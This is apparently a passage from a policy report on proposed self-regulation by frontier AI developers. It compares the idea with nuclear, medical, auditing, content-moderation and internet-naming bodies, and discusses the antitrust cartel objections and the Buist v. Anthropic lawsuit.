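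An anti-nuclear group later obtained confidential INPO reports from 1992 and 1993 and compared them with the NRC's public ones. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Study Faults NRC on Problems at Nuclear Plants*, the NRC had noted fewer than half of the shortcomings INPO identified. On operator training, INPO listed 35 problems and the NRC 13. The agency replied that INPO's lists are longer because it looks at more than safety. The newspaper could not confirm that the reports were authentic, and it is almost impossible for an outsider to settle the dispute because the reports are confidential.

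The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) could keep its reports from the public because Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors could read them. A consortium of AI companies that also kept its findings from the government would require much more trust than INPO did.

The arrangement is now under strain. Camacho reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join INPO, and that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Meanwhile, the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports a 38% cut in the agency's routine inspection hours and gives the industry's improved performance as one reason.

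### Medicine: judges elected by the judged

British doctors had less to fear from one another's mistakes than nuclear utilities did, but their regulator had more power over its members. Under an 1858 Act of Parliament, the General Medical Council (GMC) keeps the register of doctors and can end a career by removing someone from it, a power that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) lacks. Doctors dominated the council for most of its history, and in its last decades of self-regulation the profession elected most of those doctors.

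In 1976 a court convicted Harold Shipman, a general practitioner, of offences connected with obtaining the painkiller pethidine for himself. The General Medical Council sent him a warning letter, and he continued to practise. In January 2000 a jury found him guilty of murdering 15 patients, and a public inquiry led by the judge Janet Smith later identified 215 victims.

Smith's fifth report, in December 2004, criticised the GMC for looking after doctors' interests at the expense of patients. She was troubled that council members elected by doctors also had to discipline doctors, and she recommended ending the elected majority. A reform in 2003 had already cut the council from 104 members to 35, but doctors still outnumbered lay people. From January 2009 it had 12 doctors and 12 lay members, all appointed.

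Harold Shipman's case is a poor test of everyday discipline because he was a murderer whom colleagues trusted, and nobody can say whether lay members would have treated his 1976 conviction differently. It is also hard to show that the new council has made patients safer, because other checks on doctors changed too. The GMC's history still shows that legal powers and a severe penalty do not make a regulator independent of the people it regulates. SAFA would have a similar problem if the companies it assessed could choose and remove its directors.

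### Auditing: competitors who passed each other

In the United States, audit firms check the accounts of listed companies. From 1977, their professional association ran a system in which one firm reviewed another's work every three years. A Public Oversight Board, funded by the profession, supervised the reviews. None of the largest firms ever failed a review. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report around the turn of 2002, within weeks of the bankruptcy of Enron, the energy company whose misleading accounts Andersen had approved.

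INPO also relied on peer inspectors for much of its work, so using peers cannot be the whole explanation. The audit firms competed for the same clients, and each knew that another large firm would soon review it. They also had less to lose from a competitor's failure than nuclear operators did. When Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients moved to the remaining firms, whereas the customers of a failed reactor might have turned against nuclear power entirely.

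Congress ended the system that summer. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body whose five members the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints. Only two may be accountants, and most of its funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies. The board inspects the largest audit firms every year, publishes reports and can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. It keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential unless the firm fails to correct them within a year.

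Public inspectors can fail too. Between 2015 and 2017, current and former PCAOB staff helped people at the audit firm KPMG obtain confidential lists of the audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The board doesn't depend on the firms it inspects, but it does depend on whoever controls the SEC, and its political position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and transfer its duties to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The SEC's chairman asked the board's chair to resign that July, and the board entered 2026 with a smaller budget.

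### What stood behind the rules

| Case | Cost to the others when one member fails | Who checked | Heaviest penalty | Public power in the background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chemicals, 1989–2004 | A worse reputation | Mostly the company itself | Expulsion | Environmental agencies, which did not enforce the codes |
| US nuclear power since 1979 | Possible closure, and a share of the damages | INPO staff and other utilities | Loss of insurance | A regulator that can close a plant |
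| UK medicine before 2009 | Some loss of trust | The council, mostly after complaints | Loss of the right to practise | Parliament |
| US auditing before 2002 | Little, since clients go to competitors | Another audit firm | Expulsion from the association's programme | The SEC, which left inspection to the profession |

Nuclear power, the apparent success, is the only case in which members had much to lose from one another's failures, faced demanding inspections and real penalties, and knew that a public agency could step in. King and Lenox reached a similar conclusion by comparing the chemical industry with INPO. They proposed that self-regulation needs "informed outsiders" to control penalties, meaning people who know enough to judge a company and have no stake in the outcome. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King also emphasises an outside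 threat and impartial evaluation, and adds that effective programmes have a forum for revising their rules.

Four cases cannot show that each condition is necessary, or that all of them together are enough. The cases are also not a random sample, since medicine and auditing are famous for their scandals, and supporters of self-regulation like to cite INPO because it seems to have worked. Only the chemicals case offers a proper comparison between members and non-members, and its results differed for emissions and accidents. But the conditions also make sense without this evidence, because a company that gains by breaking a rule, and expects nobody to notice or act, has little reason to follow it.

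### Do frontier AI companies meet these conditions?

The developers share some exposure to each other's failures. Amodei's call for a slower pace followed an incident with a competitor's agents, and the other chief executives quickly backed him, which suggests that they thought the damage could spread. There are also few developers, which makes it easier for them to watch each other. But AI companies sell competing products, so a customer who loses confidence in one may switch to another, as Andersen's clients did. Taylor and Wolak observe that banks had less reason than utilities to police each other because the public regards finance as too essential to shut down. As businesses rely more on AI, its developers will become more like banks in this respect. A law could increase their exposure by making them all help pay for the damages from one developer's accident, as reactor operators must.

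Outside inspection has begun. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* notes that frontier developers have worked with the US Commerce Department's testing centre on evaluations before release. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. However, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. It also proposes keeping AI companies' money out of the process that defines "safe" and "tested". SAFA would not meet that condition if its founders funded it.

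Borrowing engineers from competitors, as INPO does, would bring in expertise that an AI inspectorate could hardly afford to hire. But it would also show those engineers a competitor's most valuable secrets. The head of the US offshore drilling regulator raised this difficulty when the oil spill commission considered a similar body for oil, because oil companies' technology varied more than nuclear plants' did and they guarded it from one another. The same commission insisted that the industry's lobbying association should not run any such body. AI companies would have to keep their inspectorate equally separate from their lobbying.

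No matter who inspects, outsiders also need a way to check the results. King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care because the law made every factory report the same chemicals, whether or not its owner was a member. Frontier AI has no comparable reporting that would let an economist work out in ten years whether SAFA's members had been more careful than other developers.

The companies are furthest from meeting the condition on penalties. Lawfare observes that the Frontier Model Forum includes every major frontier laboratory except Elon Musk's, but has no statutory authority, compulsory membership or government oversight. The plans for SAFA include no known penalties either, and expulsion would hurt only if outsiders insisted on membership, as the nuclear insurer does in practice. Competition law limits the penalties that the companies can set up by themselves, since agreeing to punish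 a competitor can look much like agreeing to exclude it. King and Lenox give this as one reason the chemical association was so lenient.

The threat of government intervention is real but erratic. The White House left standards to the companies, yet the administration has reportedly blocked several models. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws, mainly covering safety plans, incident reports and audits. So a company cannot easily predict what would happen if it ignored a SAFA standard, whereas a utility that ignored INPO knew which agency could close its plant.

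A voluntary programme can also weaken the threat of regulation that makes companies comply with it. The oil spill commission described how US electric utilities used a voluntary "Action Plan" to head off Environmental Protection Agency regulation of coal ash, a toxic waste from power stations. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste. If SAFA convinced Congress that a law on frontier AI was unnecessary, its members would have less to fear from ignoring its standards.

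## What happened when internet companies and bodies made rules together?

Fear of regulation also brought internet companies together. After terrorist attacks in Paris and Brussels, European legislators threatened to legislate unless the large platforms took "voluntary" steps against terrorist material. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, recounts that the companies had been wary of keeping a joint list of such material, partly because they expected governments to demand additions to it. They announced one anyway at the end of 2016. The next year Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which now runs the list.

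The list kept by the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) affects people who post on its members' platforms but have no part in the forum. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a private body that manages the internet's naming system, affects everyone who uses a web address. Both are closer precedents for a developer consortium than a chemical company's promise to clean up its own factories, because in both cases private decisions determine what outsiders can do.

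### How a fingerprint reaches other platforms

GIFCT borrowed its method from efforts against child abuse images. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed software that turns an image into a "hash", a number that works like a fingerprint. Nobody can turn the number back into the image, but a company can compare it with the hashes of new uploads. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match similar-looking images.

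GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) describes how this works between platforms. Suppose someone posts a propaganda video on YouTube:

1. YouTube finds the video and judges it to be terrorist content.
2. If the video meets the forum's criteria, YouTube adds its hash to the shared database with labels describing the content. It shares no data about the user.
3. Someone else uploads a copy to Vimeo, whose software finds the matching hash.
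4. Vimeo flags the copy for human review and decides under its own rules whether to remove it.

The database itself removes nothing, so no other company is formally required to follow YouTube's judgement. But Douek argues that, in practice, most small companies lack the resources to check each match and will tend to accept the larger companies' decisions.

At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes of some 408,000 distinct items. Members had given feedback on only about 2% of the hashes, and nearly all of it agreed with the original label. This could mean that the entries are very accurately labeled or that members rarely check one another's work.

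The criteria have also widened. According to GIFCT, the database at first covered only images and videos from groups on a United Nations sanctions list. In 2019 the forum added attackers' recordings of their own violence, and later their manifestos. About three quarters of the hashes labelled by behaviour now fall under "glorification" of terrorist acts, which is much harder to define than membership of a UN list.

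### Douek's objection to content cartels

Douek calls such arrangements "content cartels", meaning that platforms cooperate to remove material or people without adequate oversight. She does not oppose all cooperation. One of her examples is JustPaste.it, a website run by one young Polish man, which became popular with people spreading Islamic State propaganda. He could not read Arabic well enough to moderate Arabic posts. He could have removed them all, but joining GIFCT let him be more selective. Cooperation also helps when a group banned from one platform moves to another.

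Douek objects that a joint decision is harder to challenge than a single company's. A user whose video disappears may not know which company first classified it. The joint body also makes the decision look more authoritative than it is. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, the forum's members announced that they had added over 800 hashes, but outsiders could not tell whether any came from legitimate news reports. Douek also worries that the large companies' standards become everyone's standards, and that users then mistake this uniformity for independent agreement.

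The best evidence that shared lists spread mistakes comes from child protection. In 2008 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that lists child abuse images, mistakenly added the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions to its list. Internet providers using the list blocked the band's Wikipedia page without having looked at the picture, and most British users temporarily could not edit Wikipedia at all.

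GIFCT asks its members to review matches, which should stop some of these errors. How many depends on whether anyone at the second company has the time and knowledge to disagree. AI developers would face the same problem with the safety tests they share through the Frontier Model Forum. If a shared test wrongly rated a harmless ability as dangerous, every company that relied on it might withhold a useful model. They might also all release a dangerous model if the test missed a real danger. Companies using different tests would have more chances to notice it.

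Douek thinks cooperation is easiest to defend when the material is illegal and fairly easy to define, and when small companies cannot build the tools to detect it. Where material is legal and people disagree about it, she wants each platform to decide openly and give its own reasons. By that standard, AI companies have a better case for sharing a test of whether a model can break into hospital software than for agreeing on how much risk to accept for a new medical capability.

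GIFCT also has defenders. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* credits its crisis procedures with limiting the spread of attackers' livestreams and manifestos, and calls them a marked improvement on the late 2010s. Speed matters a great deal in such cases, and it would make little sense for each platform to have to find the same murder video on its own.

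### How far the forum reformed itself

GIFCT became an independent organisation in 2020 and soon commissioned BSR, a non-profit consultancy, to assess its effects on human rights. GIFCT paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control, according to BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment*. In 2021, BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism* concluded that a board made up entirely of the four founding companies was unsustainable. It recommended that GIFCT consider after two years whether to share decisions with people from outside the industry.

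GIFCT made some changes quickly. By the end of 2022, it had published a human rights policy, and its own staff had taken over management of the database from the member companies (GIFCT, 2022). The board changed more slowly. For 2026, the members elected Discord and Twitch to join Meta (formerly Facebook), Microsoft and YouTube. GIFCT says the expansion reflects BSR's recommendations, but every seat still belongs to a company. Outsiders sit on an advisory committee that can only recommend changes.

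Thirty-nine platforms belonged to the forum at the end of 2025. Seven had joined that year, including TikTok, Roblox and Anthropic. X, which had been a founder as Twitter, left to concentrate on its own safety work. A developer consortium with binding votes would have to decide whether a member could leave the day before a vote it expected to lose.

The forum has become much more open about its database. Its first transparency report, in 2019, ran to about 1,500 words and, in Douek's view, revealed very little. The latest one breaks the hashes down by type and by attack, including 119,764 that relate to a killing in Udaipur, India, in 2022. But only GIFCT and members that have signed an agreement can inspect the entries. To judge the database's effects, an outsider would also need to know how many posts members removed because of a match and how many of those removals were wrong.

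GIFCT requires its members to let users appeal, but the appeal goes to the platform that removed the post. Douek wants a successful appeal to correct the shared database too, so that the user does not have to win the same appeal on every platform. Currently, one member can tell another that a hash looks wrong, and the other may then remove it.

### A tribunal for one company

Meta created a separate body for appeals, the Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020. It hears disputes about what Meta removes or leaves up on its platforms. Under the Board's charter, Meta must carry out a ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law, but the Board's recommendations on general policy are only advice. Meta funds the Board through a trust, which makes it harder for the company to punish members for an unwelcome ruling.

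In May 2021 the Board upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but objected that it had no time limit, and Facebook then set one of two years. The ruling had no effect on Twitter or YouTube, which had also barred him. Several AI companies could give a tribunal wider reach by all signing a contract to obey it, but it would have power only over those companies, and only on the questions they had agreed to submit. If it could rule on individual models but only advise on the tests, the companies would keep control of the rules that decide most cases.

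### How the US government let go of ICANN

The internet's naming system translates names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use to find each other. The root zone file lists all the endings, such as .com and .org, and ICANN decides which endings exist and which organisation runs each of them. ICANN's decisions are hard to avoid because an ending missing from the list does not work for most internet users. A consortium of AI developers would have comparable power only while nobody outside it could build a similar model.

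The US government had influence over the internet's naming system because the internet grew out of a Defense Department network, though no statute gave it authority. Congressional Research Service's *The Future of Internet Governance* explains that the government handed management of the system to ICANN, a new California non-profit, in 1998. The government kept a contract that required the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, to approve changes to the root zone file. The NTIA never refused a change, but many people in the internet community still valued the contract as a "backstop" in case ICANN ran out of money or fell under the control of a single interest.

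In March 2014 the NTIA announced that it intended to give up this role. It would not hand the role to a government or an intergovernmental organisation, and it wanted stronger accountability arrangements at ICANN first. Working out the plans took two years. Critics in Congress feared that hostile governments would gain influence, and opponents asked a federal court in Texas to stop the transfer. The court refused, and the contract expired on 1 October 2016 (NTIA's *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (2016)).

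### What the Empowered Community can stop

The new arrangements gave legal powers to five groups, which together form the Empowered Community. The groups represent regional address registries, country-code domains such as .uk, generic domains such as .com, ordinary internet users, and governments. The Community can reject budgets and ordinary changes to the bylaws, remove directors, and recall the whole board (NRO's *ICANN Empowered Community*). It can enforce these powers under Californian law. The most important bylaws cannot change without its approval, which requires that at least three groups support the change and no more than one objects.

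The Community does use its power to approve. By early July 2026 four of the groups had supported changes to how ICANN's customers monitor its technical work, and the governments' committee had abstained. Blocking the board is harder. ICANN's bylaws require regular reviews of its accountability and security, but ICANN had repeatedly postponed them, and in May 2026 the board approved a bylaw setting terms for a further suspension. The users' committee, ALAC, petitioned the Community to reject it, warning in its *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) that nine years could pass between accountability reviews.

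ALAC needed the support of one other group within seven days. Wheeler (2026) told the Community's administrators in *Expiration of Rejection Action Petition Support Period* that none had come forward, and the petition lapsed. The other groups may have had good reasons, since ICANN was already redesigning its system of reviews. Even so, the committee that speaks for ordinary users could not reach a vote without help from a group with different interests. Patients or hospitals with a single seat in an AI consortium could be in the same position.

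People who think ICANN has broken its own rules can also use its independent review process, in which a panel of three outsiders hears the case. In a dispute over the rights to the domain ending .web, a panel unanimously found that ICANN had not dealt fairly and transparently with complaints from the registry company Afilias, according to Afilias's announcement. ICANN lost under rules it had written itself, a result that GIFCT's users have no way to get against GIFCT. A panel's finding that ICANN broke its rules is binding, but the panel often cannot award the domain or cancel a contract. BTW Media's *IRP awards and the cost of making ICANN listen* adds that cases are expensive and can take years. A process that slow would be nearly useless to an AI company challenging a six-month ban on its model.

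### The sale of .org

The most revealing test of ICANN's accountability was the proposed sale of Public Interest Registry, the non-profit that had run .org, the ending that many charities use, since 2003. In November 2019 its parent, the Internet Society, agreed to sell it to Ethos Capital, a private equity firm, for $1.13 billion (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). The sale would make the registry a for-profit company with $360 million of debt. Under the registry's contract, the sale needed ICANN's consent, which ICANN could not unreasonably withhold.

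The charities were not parties to that contract. They and other critics could write letters, protest outside ICANN's offices and speak at a public forum. The Empowered Community could not veto the sale because it had no direct power over the transfer of a registry (Domain Incite, *ICANN refuses to release more info on .org deal*).

California's attorney general, Xavier Becerra, had more leverage, since his office supervises the state's non-profits, including ICANN. In a letter ICANN received on 15 April 2020, he urged it to block the sale and threatened to take "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profits. The board had planned to decide two days later. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN's attorney general problem* (2020) reports that ICANN abruptly dropped the item from the agenda. The board refused consent on 30 April, and Ethos complained that this set a dangerous precedent.

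Nobody outside ICANN knows how the board would have voted without the letter. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) lists the letter among many considerations and gives other reasons, including the debt, the loss of non-profit status and the lack of meaningful consultation with .org's users. The board had discussed the sale about 30 times and could have reached the same conclusion without it. But as soon as the official who supervised the board objected, it put off a decision it had been ready to make, so the letter very probably influenced the outcome.

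### When outsiders gained a say

GIFCT's history supports the view that companies add outside accountability only after a controversy. It published its first transparency report and promised to become independent in 2019, two years after its founding and the same year as the Christchurch attack. ICANN is a partial exception, because the US government would not give up its contract until ICANN strengthened its accountability. After the contract ended, ICANN could postpone its reviews for years. Outsiders who want seats or veto powers in an AI consortium would therefore do well to demand them before it launches, while the companies still need something from a government, such as protection from antitrust law.

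Public authorities influenced both bodies, but their involvement did not always protect the people affected. The threat of European legislation led to GIFCT's creation. Officials can also make the same mistakes as companies. In April 2019, a French police unit told the Internet Archive, a digital library, to remove more than 500 web addresses that it called terrorist propaganda. The addresses included a page of Project Gutenberg's free classic books and a large collection of Grateful Dead recordings.

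Becerra's intervention probably helped the charities, but he had authority over ICANN because it happens to be based in California. His letter, which The Register (2020) quotes, appealed to the interests of the global internet community, "of which innumerable Californians are a part". A charity in Kenya could be grateful for the result, but it had no vote in his election. If SAFA became a non-profit in an American state, that state's attorney general might have similar authority over it, and people abroad would again have to hope that their interests matched those of the state's residents.

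## Who gains and who is shut out when leading developers set the terms?

Smaller AI companies, much like people abroad, would have to hope that a consortium shared their interests. One of them is Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI systems to banks, telecommunications networks and defence ministries. Its head, Aidan Gomez, objected the day after Amodei called for a slower pace. His essay for Cohere, *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* (13 September 2026), described the leading laboratories as "a cartel by any other name".

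### The cartel charge

A cartel is a group of competitors who agree to limit competition among themselves, usually by producing less or charging more. Gomez uses the word for a few dominant companies that want to write AI safety rules for the whole world, set the pace of AI development and have competition law relaxed while they do it. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but disputes who should write them and whose interests they should protect.

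Gomez offers two precedents. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission needed reliable bond ratings for its capital rules, so it recognised three rating agencies. It never published criteria for other firms to qualify, and 25 years later there were still only three. The agencies took payment from the companies whose bonds they rated, and later gave top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. The second precedent is from 1985, when European carmakers won an exemption from competition law by arguing that cars were complicated and safety-critical, so manufacturers had to control who sold and serviced them.

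The credit rating agencies are a warning about closed groups of evaluators, but admitting more agencies would not have solved the problem, because issuers who paid for their own ratings could still have chosen whichever agency gave the best grade. A standards body open to every AI developer could have the same weakness if each developer chose and paid its own auditor.

Unlike Gomez, who wants more parties to help write common rules, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, does not want a common pace of development. He believes each company is responsible for the safety of its own technology, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). He also expects competition to push companies towards safe models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*, compares this view with that of Jensen Huang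 of Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies use. Huang wants AI companies to "run as fast as they can". Zuckerberg also reportedly advised President Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

Competition probably rewards developers for making a model safe for its buyers. It does much less to protect non-buyers, such as a hospital whose software is attacked using the model, because customers don't pay extra for the safety of strangers.

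The critics have money at stake too. Nvidia sells more chips when developers race. Cohere presents itself as an alternative to American suppliers, and it reported "huge" interest from new customers after the US government blocked Anthropic's latest models in June 2026 (Riehl, 2026, *Cohere sees “huge” inbound after the US blocks Anthropic’s latest models*). These interests don't make Gomez wrong, but his essay deserves the same suspicion he applies to the leading developers.

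### How a safety rule can shut out a competitor

A rule can be written in good faith, apply to every developer and still favour the companies that wrote it. The simplest example is the cost of compliance. Suppose the tests, audits and paperwork for one model cost $20 million, whatever the developer's size. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.1% of that revenue on compliance, while a company with $200 million would spend 10%. The large company may also not have to change anything, if the standard describes what it was already doing.

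The definition of the frontier determines which developers must have their models tested. If the group counted every model within a year of the best one, a small developer would have to pass the full set of tests for abilities that the leaders had been selling for months. If the group counted only the very best models, that developer would avoid the tests, but it could lose business if insurers and hospitals started to insist on models that the standards body had assessed.

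Openly downloadable models are especially vulnerable to being shut out. If the standard required developers to be able to withdraw a model or monitor its use, no open model could comply, however harmless. There is a real safety reason to apply such a rule to a model that can break into hospital software, but hardly any to apply it to one that is only good for drafting letters. The main effect of a rule that covered both would be to remove cheap competition.

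However, the leading companies do not appear to share a plan against open models. According to *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026), the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter from Huang supporting open models in July 2026.

A consortium cannot order an outsider to delay a launch, but its tests could cause a delay if cloud providers required them. Such a requirement would be hard for outsiders to avoid. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) found high concentration at several layers of the AI industry, so a developer that loses one supplier of computing power may have few alternatives.

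### Do the leaders burden mainly themselves?

Amodei answers such charges by saying that his proposals burden the leading companies and spare those behind them. Part of his plan fits that description, since the outside evaluators would go only into "each frontier AI company". The limit on the rate of progress is harder to judge. If it applied only to the leading companies, others could catch up, and the leaders would be giving up a valuable advantage. If every company had to advance at the same restricted rate, the leaders would keep their lead for as long as the limit lasted.

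Revenue thresholds protect small companies more reliably. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for instance, imposes its fullest duties only on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a threshold addresses the problem of fixed costs, but it doesn't protect a large competitor such as Meta, and a small company that trains a dangerous model would escape the fullest duties.

Defenders of the companies can also point out that an ordinary cartel makes its members richer, while an AI company that holds back a model loses sales. This is a fair reply when the companies withhold one dangerous capability that customers would have paid for, but it is weaker for a general slowdown. Suppose two developers each spend an extra $5 billion to launch six months sooner. They may not win many customers from each other, and an agreement to wait could save each of them most of that money.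 Amodei's essay reportedly said that coordination would let companies slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He could mean that a company that slows down alone would lose business to its rivals, and he would probably be right, but an agreement is profitable because it relieves that same competitive pressure.

Investors seem to have noticed the possible savings. *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that Nvidia's shares fell on the Monday after the chief executives' statements, while those of Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent Alphabet rose. Those three companies buy chips, so they gain if the race becomes cheaper. But Meta's shares should have fallen if investors had expected the leaders to shut it out. One day's prices are poor evidence of what investors expected, because other news also moves them.

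The cartel may also never form. In *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, Hoffman (2026) doubts that AI companies could jointly limit production as oil-exporting countries do, because Zuckerberg wants no part of it and technology executives are used to cutthroat competition. A large competitor outside the agreement would make it hard to keep products scarce and to keep dangerous capabilities off the market. If Hoffman is right, the consortium would be less of a threat to competition but also less useful for safety.

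### When concern and self-interest point the same way

The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) thinks that Amodei is sincere but should not be setting the pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while Amodei, its chief executive, warned of serious harm. He concludes that the concern "takes a back seat" to commercial ambition. In his view, Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of others. He also expects the company to revise any proposal that gets in its way.

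Anthropic's later decision to postpone pre-training its next model by six weeks counts somewhat against this, because it acted alone and presumably lost something by waiting. Karpf could reply that a six-week delay is a small sacrifice. But his argument does not depend on anyone lying. Concern and self-interest may lead to the same policy this year and different ones next year, and outsiders would then want a safeguard other than the chief executive's conscience.

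Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would be that safeguard. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that governments require banks to admit those supervisors. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, and how much. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that evaluators who earned that much from the same funders would depend on the industry, while those who earned a fifth of it would eventually apply for jobs at Anthropic. He expects the arrangement to resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron more than banking supervision.

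His argument about pay is plausible, but it would apply equally to government inspectors, who also earn less than the people they inspect. Inspectors at least have legal powers that the company can't withdraw, whereas Anthropic can end a voluntary arrangement.

If sincerity is not enough, it would help to know how a group protecting the public would act differently from one protecting its sales. Some of those differences would be visible to outsiders.

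| What to look at | Points towards safety | Points towards profit |
|---|---|---|
| Products under restriction | Dangerous abilities, including those that members sell | Mainly cheap or free competing models |
| Models with equal test results | Members and outsiders wait equally long | Outsiders wait longer |
| End of a delay | Defenders have repaired the flaws | Members are ready to launch |
| Subject of the agreement | Tests and safeguards | Prices, customers or spending as well |
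| Members' own use of a withheld model | Restricted too | Unrestricted, including to build the next model |

Equal treatment would be the most informative of these, especially if the people grading the tests did not know whose model it was. It would also take the longest to establish, because a group that ruled on ten models a year could slightly favour its members for several years before anyone could distinguish the bias from chance. Finding equal treatment would show only that the companies had been fair to one another's businesses, and patients and hospitals might care more about whether the delay was wise.

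### The request for an antitrust exemption

If the companies had an antitrust exemption, they might not need to conceal a commercial motive. Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in their Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. They do not want to forbid safety talks, and they propose a structure for them until better leadership arrives in Washington. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to exempt companies this powerful, the Associated Press reports.

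The case for some relief from antitrust law is that careful companies avoid anything that might provoke a lawsuit. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that joint testing and shared information could reduce catastrophic risks, and that fear of antitrust enforcement may deter companies from cooperating even when the benefits are clear. Lawfare has suggested that Congress create a safe harbour, a defined set of activities that companies could undertake without legal risk. Cybersecurity firms already have a similar exemption for sharing information about threats.

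The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted antitrust specialists in November for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Nearly all of the unnamed contributors opposed a special exemption from antitrust law, but many wanted the smaller step of guidance from the enforcement agencies, for example through advance review of a planned agreement. One contributor recalled a long history of industries "setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". The steel conduit case would be an example.

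Advance review seems better for outsiders than a broad exemption. The companies could learn whether sharing a test for hospital attacks was lawful, and people harmed by a wider agreement could still sue. A broad exemption would remove one of the few ways outsiders can challenge the group.

### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

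The plaintiffs allege that the four companies broke the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. Nobody's subscription price went up, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge". As Levine (2026) explains in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, a subscription buys both today's model and later improvements, so if the companies agree to improve more slowly, the subscriber gets less for the same money. If the agreement made a $20 monthly subscription worth only $19, the overcharge would be $1 a month. The plaintiffs are asking for three times their losses and an order to end the agreement.

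The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public. They treat Amodei's essay of 12 September as an offer and the other chief executives' replies as acceptance. They also cite the *Pacing the Frontier* statement from July and OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September that it had been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. To show intent, they argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, citing Amodei's remark that a waiver would be needed and Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for one.

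The plaintiffs' case has several weaknesses. Three executives praised an essay by a fourth, but they did not necessarily promise him or one another anything by doing so. Musk's reply was three words long. OpenAI's confirmation concerned a standards body, and SpaceXAI was not part of that work. The plaintiffs also concede that any effect on products has not yet appeared, because models take months to develop. Even later, someone would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the alleged agreement, and the companies could blame a slow year on technical trouble. In a separate case, a California judge dismissed an antitrust claim by ChatGPT users against Microsoft over OpenAI's use of its cloud service (Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*). That claim rested on a different theory, so the ruling is only a mild warning that this one could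 fail too.

According to Levine, the companies had received the complaint by 3 October but had not answered it. Their answers were due in mid-October, and the court scheduled a first case conference for 23 December. The court had not certified the four subscribers to represent anyone else.

The case suggests that an antitrust court can settle little of the dispute over legitimacy, whatever the outcome. The plaintiffs don't allege that the safety concerns are fake, or object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or even an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that private agreements between profit-seeking companies themselves endanger safety. But one of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors warned that US law may not allow a court to weigh safety benefits against harm to competition. A judge could then strike down a delay for restraining trade even if it was wise, or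 leave a foolish one in place because nobody could prove an agreement.

Antitrust complaints also come mainly from people who wanted more of a product. A subscriber can complain that a model came too late, but a hospital that thinks five companies released a model too early has not been harmed by a loss of competition and would need another kind of lawsuit.

### Who would still be absent

Admitting Cohere and Meta to the group would address much of the complaint about competitors. But because both companies also sell AI, most of the people entitled to a say under the all-affected principle would still be left out.

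Paying users have some influence because they can cancel their subscriptions. The many users who pay nothing have less, and they fall outside the class in *Buist*. Users also want different things. Some want the strongest model available, while others mainly want models that won't help a stranger steal from their bank accounts.

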